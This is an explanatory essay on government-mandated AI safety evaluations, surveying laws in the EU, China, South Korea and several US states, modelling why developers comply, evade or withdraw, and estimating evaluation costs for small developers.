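# Do required AI safety evaluations produce compliance or evasion, and does public support change the answer?

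## Which AI developers must have their systems evaluated before release?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Developers began running these tests voluntarily, and a few large companies still design many of them. Since 2023, governments have made some of this testing compulsory. China acted early, with rules for chatbots and other generative services open to the public. The European Union, South Korea and three American states followed with laws that vary widely in scope. A mandate is a legal duty to carry out or undergo an evaluation, enforced by a penalty or a bar on release.

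In December 2026, most small developers of general-purpose AI in the United States are not required to have their systems evaluated. Where a mandate does apply, how much it achieves depends on how developers respond. A company with its own testers and lawyers can absorb a new requirement. A small developer, meaning one without such staff, may lack the capacity (the people, skill, money, computing power and tools) to carry out the evaluation properly. It might then cut corners or give up the product, and some governments offer public help in the hope of preventing this.

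### From a question to a decision

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether its new model Claude Opus 4 could help people without specialist training plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a release), participants had up to two days to write an acquisition plan. Some used only the internet, others also had the model, and graders scored the plans against a rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, so access to the model multiplied the average score by about 2.5.

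Anthropic's own policy called for tighter security and stronger filters on any model that could substantially help such people. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 could do so, but it had not concluded that the model could. It released Opus 4 with these protections as a precaution.

A different tester could have made different choices at every step. Participants with little practice using the model would probably have scored lower. A developer can test an early version and ship a later one. Making a decision based on 25 against 63 also requires a threshold, preferably set before anyone sees the result. A law can regulate any of these steps, or it can regulate only the final report and leave the steps to the developer.

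### Who tests, and who sees the result

The lightest mandate requires developers to test their own systems and publish the results. California's law on the most advanced models works roughly this way. The developer chooses and runs the tests, then publishes a report. The state can act if the report is false or if the developer departs from its published plan, but readers have little way to judge the quality of the testing.

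Under a filing mandate, the developer also does the testing but submits the results to a government agency. These mandates differ in whether the agency must accept the filing before release. In China, a provider can't open a chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts its filing, which is based on the provider's own testing with a bank of questions. In South Korea, the largest developers send their results to a ministry but don't need its approval before release.

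Other mandates require a third-party assessment by a body independent of both the developer and the regulator, though they differ considerably in what that body examines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, distinguishes an "audit", which checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, from an "assessment", which checks whether the framework and the developer's measures against the risks it detects are adequate. A company that fully follows a weak framework would pass the audit but could fail the assessment.

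Governments can also do the testing themselves if they require developers to give them access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in September 2025. Their bill would force developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a rule needs an agency with enough testers, a point the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes about a proposal for compulsory evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could ship once a deadline had passed. The mandate would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools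 to keep pace with each release, and with too few testers it would only make developers wait.

### What a developer can do about a mandate

Suppose a twelve-person firm sells software for ranking job applicants, and the law requires it to test the software for unfair treatment before release. The firm complies if it tests the version it plans to sell and fixes the problems it finds. If it fills in a template, attaches figures that nobody in the office could explain and changes nothing, its compliance is only formal, because it has produced the document without doing the work the document is meant to show.

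The firm could instead redesign the product so that a recruiter ranks the applicants and the software only sorts applications by date. If the law's definition no longer covers the product, this is avoidance, which is lawful. Selling the product untested, or reporting results from a different version, is evasion. The firm may also decide that the market isn't worth the effort and withdraw the product or never launch it, which is exit.

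Outsiders will often struggle to tell these apart. A regulator who tallies posted documents will count formal compliance as a success. A missing document may mean that the firm broke the law, that the law never applied to it, or that the firm has stopped selling. Even an honest test with a good result covers only the harms the testers thought of. Posted documents, passed tests and safer systems are different outcomes, so a study that measures one has not measured the others.

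### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Seven sets of rules make up most of the binding law on evaluating advanced or high-risk AI. Several of them use the amount of computation in training, measured in arithmetic operations, as a proxy for a model's capability. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which only very expensive training runs reach.

| Law | Who is covered | Duty before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
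|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates; no revenue test | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
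| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | Providers of AI for hiring, credit, education and other listed uses, or within products such as medical devices; any size | Risk management, testing, technical documentation and a conformity assessment | The provider itself for most listed uses; an accredited outside body for some biometric systems and many regulated products | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower |
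| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Providers of public generative services that could influence opinion or mobilise people; any size | Safety self-assessment and a filing that the regulator must accept before launch | Provincial and national offices of the Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service; fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models, from 10²⁶ operations; providers of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health, hiring and lending, any size | Advanced models: assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry. High-impact AI: check whether the system falls in the category, and keep a risk-management plan | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000); no fines for at least the first year |
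| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report that summarises risk assessments | State attorney general, after the fact | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
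| Illinois, SB 315 (enacted in mid-2026; audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, on much the same definitions | Publish safety protocols and risk assessments; undergo a yearly compliance audit | Independent auditor | Amount not confirmed |

Of these rules, only China's require a government office to accept a filing before a chatbot can open to the public. The EU's high-risk rules will also keep a product off the market until it has passed a conformity assessment, but for most of the listed uses the provider carries out that assessment itself. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them until December 2027. A start-up that sells hiring software in Paris therefore has no evaluation duty yet under this part of the Act.

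South Korea's law has broad requirements but very limited penalties. Companies can be fined only for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative where the law requires one, or defying an order from the ministry. A company that skips a risk assessment would therefore face no fine unless the ministry ordered it to fix the problem and it refused. The ministry has also promised not to levy fines for at least a year from January 2026.

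The three American state laws are very similar. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), developers in all three states must disclose how they assess risks and keep their models safe, and must notify the state of any critical safety incident. The laws focus on catastrophic harm, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three, describes them as legislation around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a fair description that does not include testing. No state specifies a test that a model must take or a score it must reach. Developers write their own frameworks, with whatever evaluations they think fit, and are legally required to follow them.

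New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of an amendment that removed this prohibition. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. The remaining differences are modest. For example, New York requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

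Illinois adds an outside check. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the state's statute as the third in an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions, to which Illinois "adds the audit layer". According to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), the audits are yearly, begin in 2028 and concern compliance. Because a yearly audit isn't timed to a model's release, a model could come out in March and an auditor might first look at the developer's conduct in December.

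Colorado has weakened its requirements. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required many companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like to carry out impact assessments. It would have reached far more ordinary firms than the frontier laws do. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". When the law was replaced, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both had suits pending against the original. An executive order of December 2025 had set up a task force in that department solely to challenge state AI laws, so the surviving state mandates also carry some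 legal risk.

### Washington: voluntary access and two bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) places Executive Order 14409 among several orders in which President Donald Trump has tried both to strengthen the industry and to restrain the states. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to build a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part would let the government examine a frontier model for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly states that the framework authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A September accord between Trump and the heads of six companies, which provides for internal and external auditors, is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats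 set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Testing is voluntary, but a company deciding whether to accept the government's invitation has reason to consider how the government has recently restricted AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it, and the White House reportedly pressured OpenAI to restrict a coming release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

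Two bills would replace invitation with duty. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, sorts developers into tiers:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report by the time it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses, restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework.
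- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year. It could not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings.
- For a "very large" developer, the figures being $5 billion and $10 billion, a licensed verification organisation would assess whether its precautions are adequate and report at least every six months, on models in internal use as well as on released ones.

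Companies that breached the publishing, auditing or incident-reporting duties would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far heavier than any state's, and each day would count as a new violation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The duty on very large developers would start only a year after the government had licensed a first organisation with room to take on the work, evidently because the drafters worried about a shortage of assessors.

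It is unclear whether the bill will pass. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this and lets stricter state laws stand. No full text had followed by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses with the old Congress and must be reintroduced.

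The American AI Security Act comes closer to pure government testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence committees. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology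 had identified the same weakness in the CAISI proposal. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, so the bill would depend heavily on how many evaluators the NSA can spare.

### Where small developers meet a mandate

The state frontier laws put their heaviest duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company that large has lawyers, and one that trains models at 10²⁶ operations has staff who can test them. In California, a smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold must still provide a basic report on each new model, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. Bills that do not concern testing also set exemptions by size. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require operators to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's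 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and would apply to an operator that offers such a system to others only if it earned at least $500 million from the system the year before.

Revenue is a rough guide to danger. A laboratory could spend billions on a model, sell little, and avoid the states' heavier duties for years. The FRONTIER Act would cover many such firms through its spending test, but it also requires revenue above $50 million, so a company that sold nothing would escape both the Act and the states' heavier duties. The Act counts the computing used for a model's original training run as well as any later fine-tuning of "a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could make a small company a frontier developer because it fine-tuned a very large model that someone else trained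 and gave away, though it is unclear whether the drafters intended this. Such a company would have to report on each new model and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to do so.

Industry representatives often argue that state AI laws hurt small firms most. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples were age verification and conflicting definitions of AI products. Even if he is right about those, his argument has little bearing on the frontier laws, which cover almost no small businesses.

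Small developers do face evaluation mandates elsewhere. China's filing requirement has no minimum for revenue or computing power, so a start-up with a public chatbot must meet the same requirement as the largest platforms. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to firms of any size, with a lower cap on fines for small ones. Its rules for general-purpose models also have no revenue minimum, but their threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure, is still beyond the reach of most small companies. South Korea's high-impact category also includes small providers, though there are no fines for now.

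Some sectors also have their own rules, some of which are older than the current wave of AI laws. In the United States, even a five-person company generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling software that detects tumours in scans. New York City forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor, sometimes a small one, often has to supply the data or arrange the audit. The city can impose penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

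## Why would a developer comply, evade or withdraw?

A company that skips a required test saves money now and risks a fine later. Economists have analysed lawbreaking as this kind of gamble since the 1960s. Their account fits a company that is able to run the test and would rather not, but it fits less well when a small developer wants to comply and lacks staff who know how.

### Weighing the fine

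The classic text is economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker 1974). Becker meant his theory to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences. He argues that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in another way. On his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

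Suppose an offence brings in an income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is worth f in money. The expected utility of the offence is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value the offender places on a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Which of them matters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Someone who is risk-neutral, and so values a gamble at its average payoff, cares only about p multiplied by f. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters that person exactly as much as a certain fine of $100,000. People who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and people who dislike risk do the reverse. Judges have often remarked that certainty deters better than severity. If they are right, Becker reasoned, offenders must on balance like risk.

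Becker's theory implies that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives what the offender loses. Becker saw possible obstacles to this policy, such as judges and juries who won't convict.

Small developers are also harder to deter with large fines. A company worth $400,000 can't pay a $10 million fine, and if its owners have limited liability, any penalty above that amount adds very little deterrence. To deter such companies, a regulator has to catch a reasonable share of them, which takes staff.

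Becker's equation for the number of offences also has a third variable for everything else that influences the decision to offend, including how law-abiding a person is. He said little about what makes people law-abiding.

### Knowing the rule and feeling bound by it

Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, studied what influenced Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules for agriculture. They distinguished calculated motives, which come from comparing the cost of obeying with the risk of a penalty, from normative motives, which come from a sense of duty, and social motives, which come from a wish for other people's approval. They also considered whether farmers knew the rules and could follow them.

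Awareness was critical to compliance, and the normative and social motives influenced it as much as the calculated ones. The inspectors' manner also mattered, but not in the way much of the earlier literature had supposed. Formality helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire.

The finding on awareness carries over easily to AI, because a fine can't deter a developer who doesn't know that the law applies. If the FRONTIER Act passed, for instance, a small company that fine-tuned a very large model might be covered without knowing it. However, *Information, interests, and environmental regulation*, another study of Danish farmers, found that information affects compliance less strongly and less directly than one might expect.

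Coercion could backfire by crowding out people's own reasons for doing the right thing. *Certainty of Punishment* points to research in which explicit financial incentives have this effect, particularly when the sums are small. A manager who tested his product because he thought he ought to may begin to see the fine as the price of not testing. On this reasoning, New York City's $500 penalty for a first violation of its hiring law is risky, since few companies would fear it and some might treat it as a fee.

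Regulators still need penalties. *Regulation and Compliance Motivations* found that traditional regulation was more effective than a voluntary approach alone. Fear of punishment and a sense of duty both motivated people to act, and inspections, reputation among peers and attitudes to government helped explain the strength of both motivations. An earlier study of Danish farm rules, *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), found that the choices of enforcement agencies did more for compliance than the styles of individual inspectors. May and Winter also cautioned against relying on a cooperative style, because they found evidence that agricultural organisations had captured the enforcement process.

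The Danish evidence comes from farms that municipal authorities inspect. Most AI developers have never dealt with an inspector, so the motives may not have the same relative weight among them. Still, a sense of duty and a concern for reputation plausibly matter to AI developers, because several companies tested their models before any law required it.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

If some companies will obey once somebody explains the rule and others only under threat, a regulator has to choose how to approach a company it doesn't know. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion and sanctions in a pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains the purpose of the rule and asks the company to comply. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters and civil penalties. Criminal penalties and the loss of a licence are at the top.

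The regulator should expect to spend most of its time at the base of the pyramid, where intervention is cheapest. But Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) describes the gentle methods as likely to work only while the regulator is able and willing to use the severe ones. *Responsive regulation*, on Braithwaite's website, says that signalling the ability to escalate encourages companies to cooperate early. Braithwaite also wants third parties involved, because he thinks that business will otherwise capture and corrupt the regulator. The capture that May and Winter found in Denmark gives that worry some support. Braithwaite and his colleagues later added a second pyramid, of supports, in which the regulator builds on what a company already does well.

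Existing AI laws have only parts of this structure. South Korea's comes closest in form, because the ministry issues an order before any fine for a skipped risk assessment. But the maximum fine is about $20,000, which would hardly affect a large developer. California's fines for large developers go much higher, but the state acts only after a violation, with few milder steps before a fine.

A responsive regulator has to judge effort as well as results. Valerie Braithwaite (2007) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that tax authorities should impose more severe sanctions when a taxpayer makes no genuine effort to meet the standard, and step back down once the taxpayer cooperates. Applied to AI testing, this approach would protect a small developer that ran an honest but clumsy evaluation. It would also require officials who can tell a clumsy evaluation from a template filled in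 with little effort.

### Unable or unwilling

In the 1990s, scholars of international law argued over whether states break treaties because they can't comply or because nobody forces them to. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that states very often breach treaties without deliberately deciding to do so for advantage. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) disagreed with that view, but summarises the causes Chayes and Chayes gave instead: ambiguous treaty language, states' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. It calls scholars with this outlook the "managerial" school, because they treat a breach as a problem to manage. The school recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial assistance, and transparency. It saw little use for punishment, which it considered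 costly and usually misdirected.

The managerial scholars could point out that most states keep most of their treaties even though enforcement is rare. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little of them. They compared this with a school orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals but may play no more wrong notes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. A board member who counts only the mistakes will wrongly conclude that the rehearsals were a waste of money.

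She would need to measure the difficulty of the music. The equivalent for a treaty is what Downs and colleagues call its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their illustrative model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even permanent retaliation isn't enough. The exact figures come from the assumptions they chose, but the argument depends only on the general pattern.

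An AI law's depth is how far a developer must depart from its current practice to comply. The duty in California and New York to publish a safety framework and follow it requires little change from a large developer that already had one. Even perfect compliance with such a law would be weak evidence of how the same company would behave if a required test could stop a profitable release. For a small company, though, even a modest testing rule can be very deep. The twelve-person firm with its hiring software has no tester and no procedure, so it would have to change a great deal.

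The two positions are easier to reconcile for companies than the tone of the dispute suggests, although neither side was writing about companies, which answer to courts and can leave a market. The threat of a fine can persuade a developer to run a test only if the developer has some chance of running it properly, and technical help is useful only if the developer has a reason to run the test.

Chayes and Chayes also warn that complying with a rule may not achieve its purpose. The parties to the international whaling convention fully observed the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An evaluation mandate could fail in the same way if every developer passed a test that missed the real danger.

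### A small model

A little arithmetic shows how penalties and capacity interact. The model below is an illustration, with invented figures that don't estimate any real company's costs. A firm has a product ready and must decide whether to attempt the required evaluation. Six quantities matter:

- C is the cost of trying to comply.
- s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. It measures the firm's capacity.
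- p is the chance that the regulator catches a firm that hasn't complied.
- F is the penalty if it does.
- m is the cost of knowingly not trying, such as a bad conscience or the loss of a customer's trust.
- V is the value of releasing the product.

A firm that tries pays C. With probability 1 − s the attempt fails, which leaves the firm non-compliant and exposed to the penalty like anyone else. Trying therefore costs C + (1 − s)pF on average. A firm that doesn't try costs itself pF + m. Trying is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, if

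C ≤ spF + m.

If both options cost more than V, the firm gives up the product, which is exit.

In this example, C = $150,000, s = 0.5, p = 0.2, F = $1 million, m = $20,000 and V = $300,000. Trying costs $150,000 plus half of the $200,000 expected penalty, or $250,000. Not trying costs $220,000, so the firm releases the product untested. The table shows how the result changes with different figures.

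| Change from the starting point | Cost of trying | Cost of not trying | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $220,000 | Evades |
| Chance of being caught doubles to 0.4 | $350,000 | $420,000 | Exits |
| Chance of success rises to 0.8 | $190,000 | $220,000 | Tries to comply |
| Both of these | $230,000 | $420,000 | Tries to comply |
| Cost of trying falls to $100,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 | Tries to comply |
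| Cost of trying falls to $100,000, with no enforcement | $100,000 | $20,000 | Evades |

Doubling the chance of being caught makes trying to comply cheaper for the firm than not trying. But the firm would fail half the time even if it tried, so the change also raises the cost of trying above what the product is worth. The firm therefore withdraws the product, although the regulator wanted it to comply. That may be a good result if the product was dangerous, but a poor one if the firm merely lacked a competent tester.

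If capacity improves while enforcement stays at its original level, the expected penalty for a firm that does nothing is still $200,000, but a firm that tries to comply now avoids that penalty four times out of five instead of half the time. In the formula, s multiplies pF, so a penalty gives a firm more reason to try when its capacity is higher. A firm with no chance of success gains nothing by trying, however large the fine, so raising the penalty can only make it withdraw.

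When s is 0.5, the firm in the model tries to comply only if its chance of being caught is between 26% and 30%. It evades below that range and withdraws above it, and no regulator could set enforcement that precisely. When s is 0.8, the range widens to about 16% to 75%, so a regulator could misjudge enforcement badly and the firm would still seriously try to comply.

The last two rows of the table show a cheaper kind of help, such as a grant or free software, that cuts the cost of trying by $50,000. This help changes the firm's decision under the original enforcement but not without enforcement, because doing nothing then costs the firm only $20,000. Support alone could work only if it cut the cost of trying to $20,000, or if the firm cared much more about doing its duty, a motive that Winter and May studied.

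A regulator could also follow the responsive approach and not penalize any firm that had made a genuine effort. Trying would then cost a firm $150,000, compared with $220,000 for not trying, so the firm would try even with its original capacity. But half of such firms would still fail the evaluation, and someone would have to help them fix the problem.

### What the model leaves out

The model predicts only whether a firm tries to comply. Even when s is 0.8, one in five firms that try will fail, and success means only that a firm has passed the test.

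The most serious omission is formal compliance, in which a firm submits a plausible report without doing the testing. Suppose such a report costs $30,000 and the regulator detects only 5% of them. With the $1 million fine and the $20,000 cost of knowingly not trying, the expected total is $100,000, far below the $190,000 that an honest attempt costs the more capable firm in the table. Support that seemed sufficient there would therefore no longer be enough. The regulator would have to detect at least 14% of the empty reports for honest work to cost no more than faking it. Avoidance would give the firm another option.

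The model also assumes that the firm can pay the penalty. If the firm could lose at most $400,000, not trying to comply would cost it $100,000 on average. Trying would cost $166,000 even with the better chance of success, so the firm would evade. Greater capacity to comply makes a penalty more effective, but here the firm's small assets have already removed most of the penalty's effect.

The model covers a single release, but firms learn from one release to the next. A first evaluation is likely to be the most expensive and the most prone to failure, because the firm has to find its tools and train its staff. A firm that expects to release five products might accept a loss on the first test to make the other four cheaper. Temporary support could then have a lasting effect, which a cost comparison for one product would not show.

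Finally, public support changes only C or s in the model, but it could also change p and m. An adviser who visits the firm may notice violations and report them, which raises p. If firms fear this, they may turn the adviser away, and if the agency promises confidentiality, p might fall. The visit could also change m. A manager who has had the rule explained in person can no longer plead ignorance and may feel more bound by it, or he may treat a friendly visit from the state as sufficient approval. Theory doesn't settle which of these effects is larger.

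### When developers race each other

A developer that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a branch of game theory models this competition as a race. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled two teams competing for a large prize. At each step, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves faster. Skipping them raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out all of that team's gains. Teams tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most, and the researchers calculated which strategies would dominate a population of 100 teams in the long run.

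The outcome without any regulation depends on the risk. If a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, their formulas give three zones:

- When the chance of disaster is below about 33%, the racers earn more by skipping precautions, both individually and as a group.
- Between about 33% and 78%, the group would do better if everyone were careful, but each team gains by being careless.
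- Above about 78%, carelessness is so likely to end in disaster that the teams choose to be careful.

A mandate is needed only in the middle zone. Han and colleagues found that punishing careless teams at every level of risk can also suppress carelessness in the low-risk zone, where carelessness is beneficial by the model's measure. They call this over-regulation. A regulator could in principle punish only where the risk justified it, but regulators rarely know how large the risk is early in a technology's life.

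Their alternative is to let two teams choose, before the race, whether to commit to taking precautions. A team that commits and then skips precautions is slowed down as punishment, either by the other team or by an outside institution. A team that declines to commit can skip them without punishment. In the low-risk zone, most teams decline and openly skip precautions. In the middle zone, fewer teams skip precautions than under punishment alone, especially when punishment is not very efficient. This is partly because the careful teams take precautions only when their rival has also committed. A team that refuses to commit therefore gains no head start, because its rival will skip precautions too.

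This arrangement still needs sanctions, because some teams in the model sign the agreement and then cheat when punishment is inefficient. The result therefore doesn't support promises without penalties, such as Trump's September accord with six companies. California's law is closer to the model because it penalises large developers for breaking their own commitments. But it also requires those developers to have a framework, whereas the model prevents over-regulation by leaving teams free to decline the agreement.

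The conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The race is short, and the prize is much larger than anything the teams earn along the way. Precautions always slow a team down and never help it sell its product. Most important, the model includes only the racers' own gains and losses. At a 30% chance of disaster, careless teams together come out about 5% ahead on the prize, because they move 1.5 times as fast and have a 70% chance of keeping the winnings (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The model therefore classifies precautions as doing more harm than good even at that level of risk. If disasters also hurt the public, as the catastrophic incidents in California's law would, carelessness would be desirable under fewer conditions, and perhaps under none.

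All teams in the model are also equally able to take precautions, and a team that tries to be careful always succeeds. Han and colleagues mention the concern that heavy regulation favours large companies over start-ups, but they can't test it with this model. Their results apply more to a contest between leading laboratories than to a small developer that would fail the evaluation half the time.

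They also note that an AI developer can usually deploy its system and start earning at once, while a vaccine maker must first wait for the authorities to approve the vaccine. They left the vaccine case for later work, but China's filing rule for chatbots already resembles it. A provider that respects the rule gains nothing by skipping the test, because it can't launch without it, so any temptation is to cut corners on the test itself.

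## What does a required evaluation cost a small developer?

The imaginary firm in the model above paid $150,000 to attempt an evaluation. Published estimates for a firm with one high-risk product under the EU AI Act range from about €50,000 to €400,000. Most of the difference comes from whether the firm already has a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and corrects its products. Testing is a modest part of either figure.

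### Before and around the test

A developer must first find out whether the law covers it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists what an organisation must establish before it can apply any of the Act's obligations: which AI systems it uses or supplies, its role in relation to each, where people use the outputs, who controls the purpose, whether anyone has modified or rebranded the system, and who holds the documentation. A twelve-person firm that sells hiring software built on another company's model could probably answer half of these. It would need a lawyer for the rest, because small firms and individual developers often can't interpret the legal terms themselves (*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, 2026). The lawyer would charge about the same however many customers the product has.

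Next the firm needs a test, and many harms have no agreed one. The most detailed cost estimates come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered while drafting the Act. They found that testing costs for other regulated products ranged from €100 to €1 million, and settled on €10,000 for a company that already tests its products and owns the equipment. The experts at their workshop declined to endorse that figure and suggested AI testing might cost more because it had no common procedures.

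Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the planned requirements would cost €29,277 for a single AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. The largest item was robustness and accuracy, at €10,733, or a little over a third of the total. It is the only item that resembles a safety evaluation. The rest pays for human oversight, record-keeping, information for users and checks on training data.

An outside assessment would add as much as €23,000. The firm's own staff would spend 150 hours on the technical file, at €32 an hour. An accredited assessor would spend about 50 hours on the system, including 19 on testing, at €300 to €400 an hour. Most of the workshop's participants thought €32 was too low for AI specialists. The estimates also leave out fees for lawyers and consultants, whom small firms rely on more than large ones do. But Renda and colleagues would cut the compliance cost by about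 36%, because firms already do some of the work and learn over time. A firm that has never done formal testing won't save that much, so the totals are probably too low for the smallest developers.

Waiting also costs money, because a firm with one unreleased product has to keep paying salaries while it waits for an assessment. For comparison, Renda and colleagues cite two national schemes that certify the security of IT products. The French one costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes around three months, and the Dutch one costs about €40,000 and takes up to two months. AI assessments could be slower at first, because qualified assessors were in very short supply.

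### Computing power and repeated tests

Computing costs are easier to measure because they appear on an invoice. The best figures are for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the costs of running three leading models on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One pass through a benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270, and for a benchmark of 500 programming problems the range was $715 to $935.

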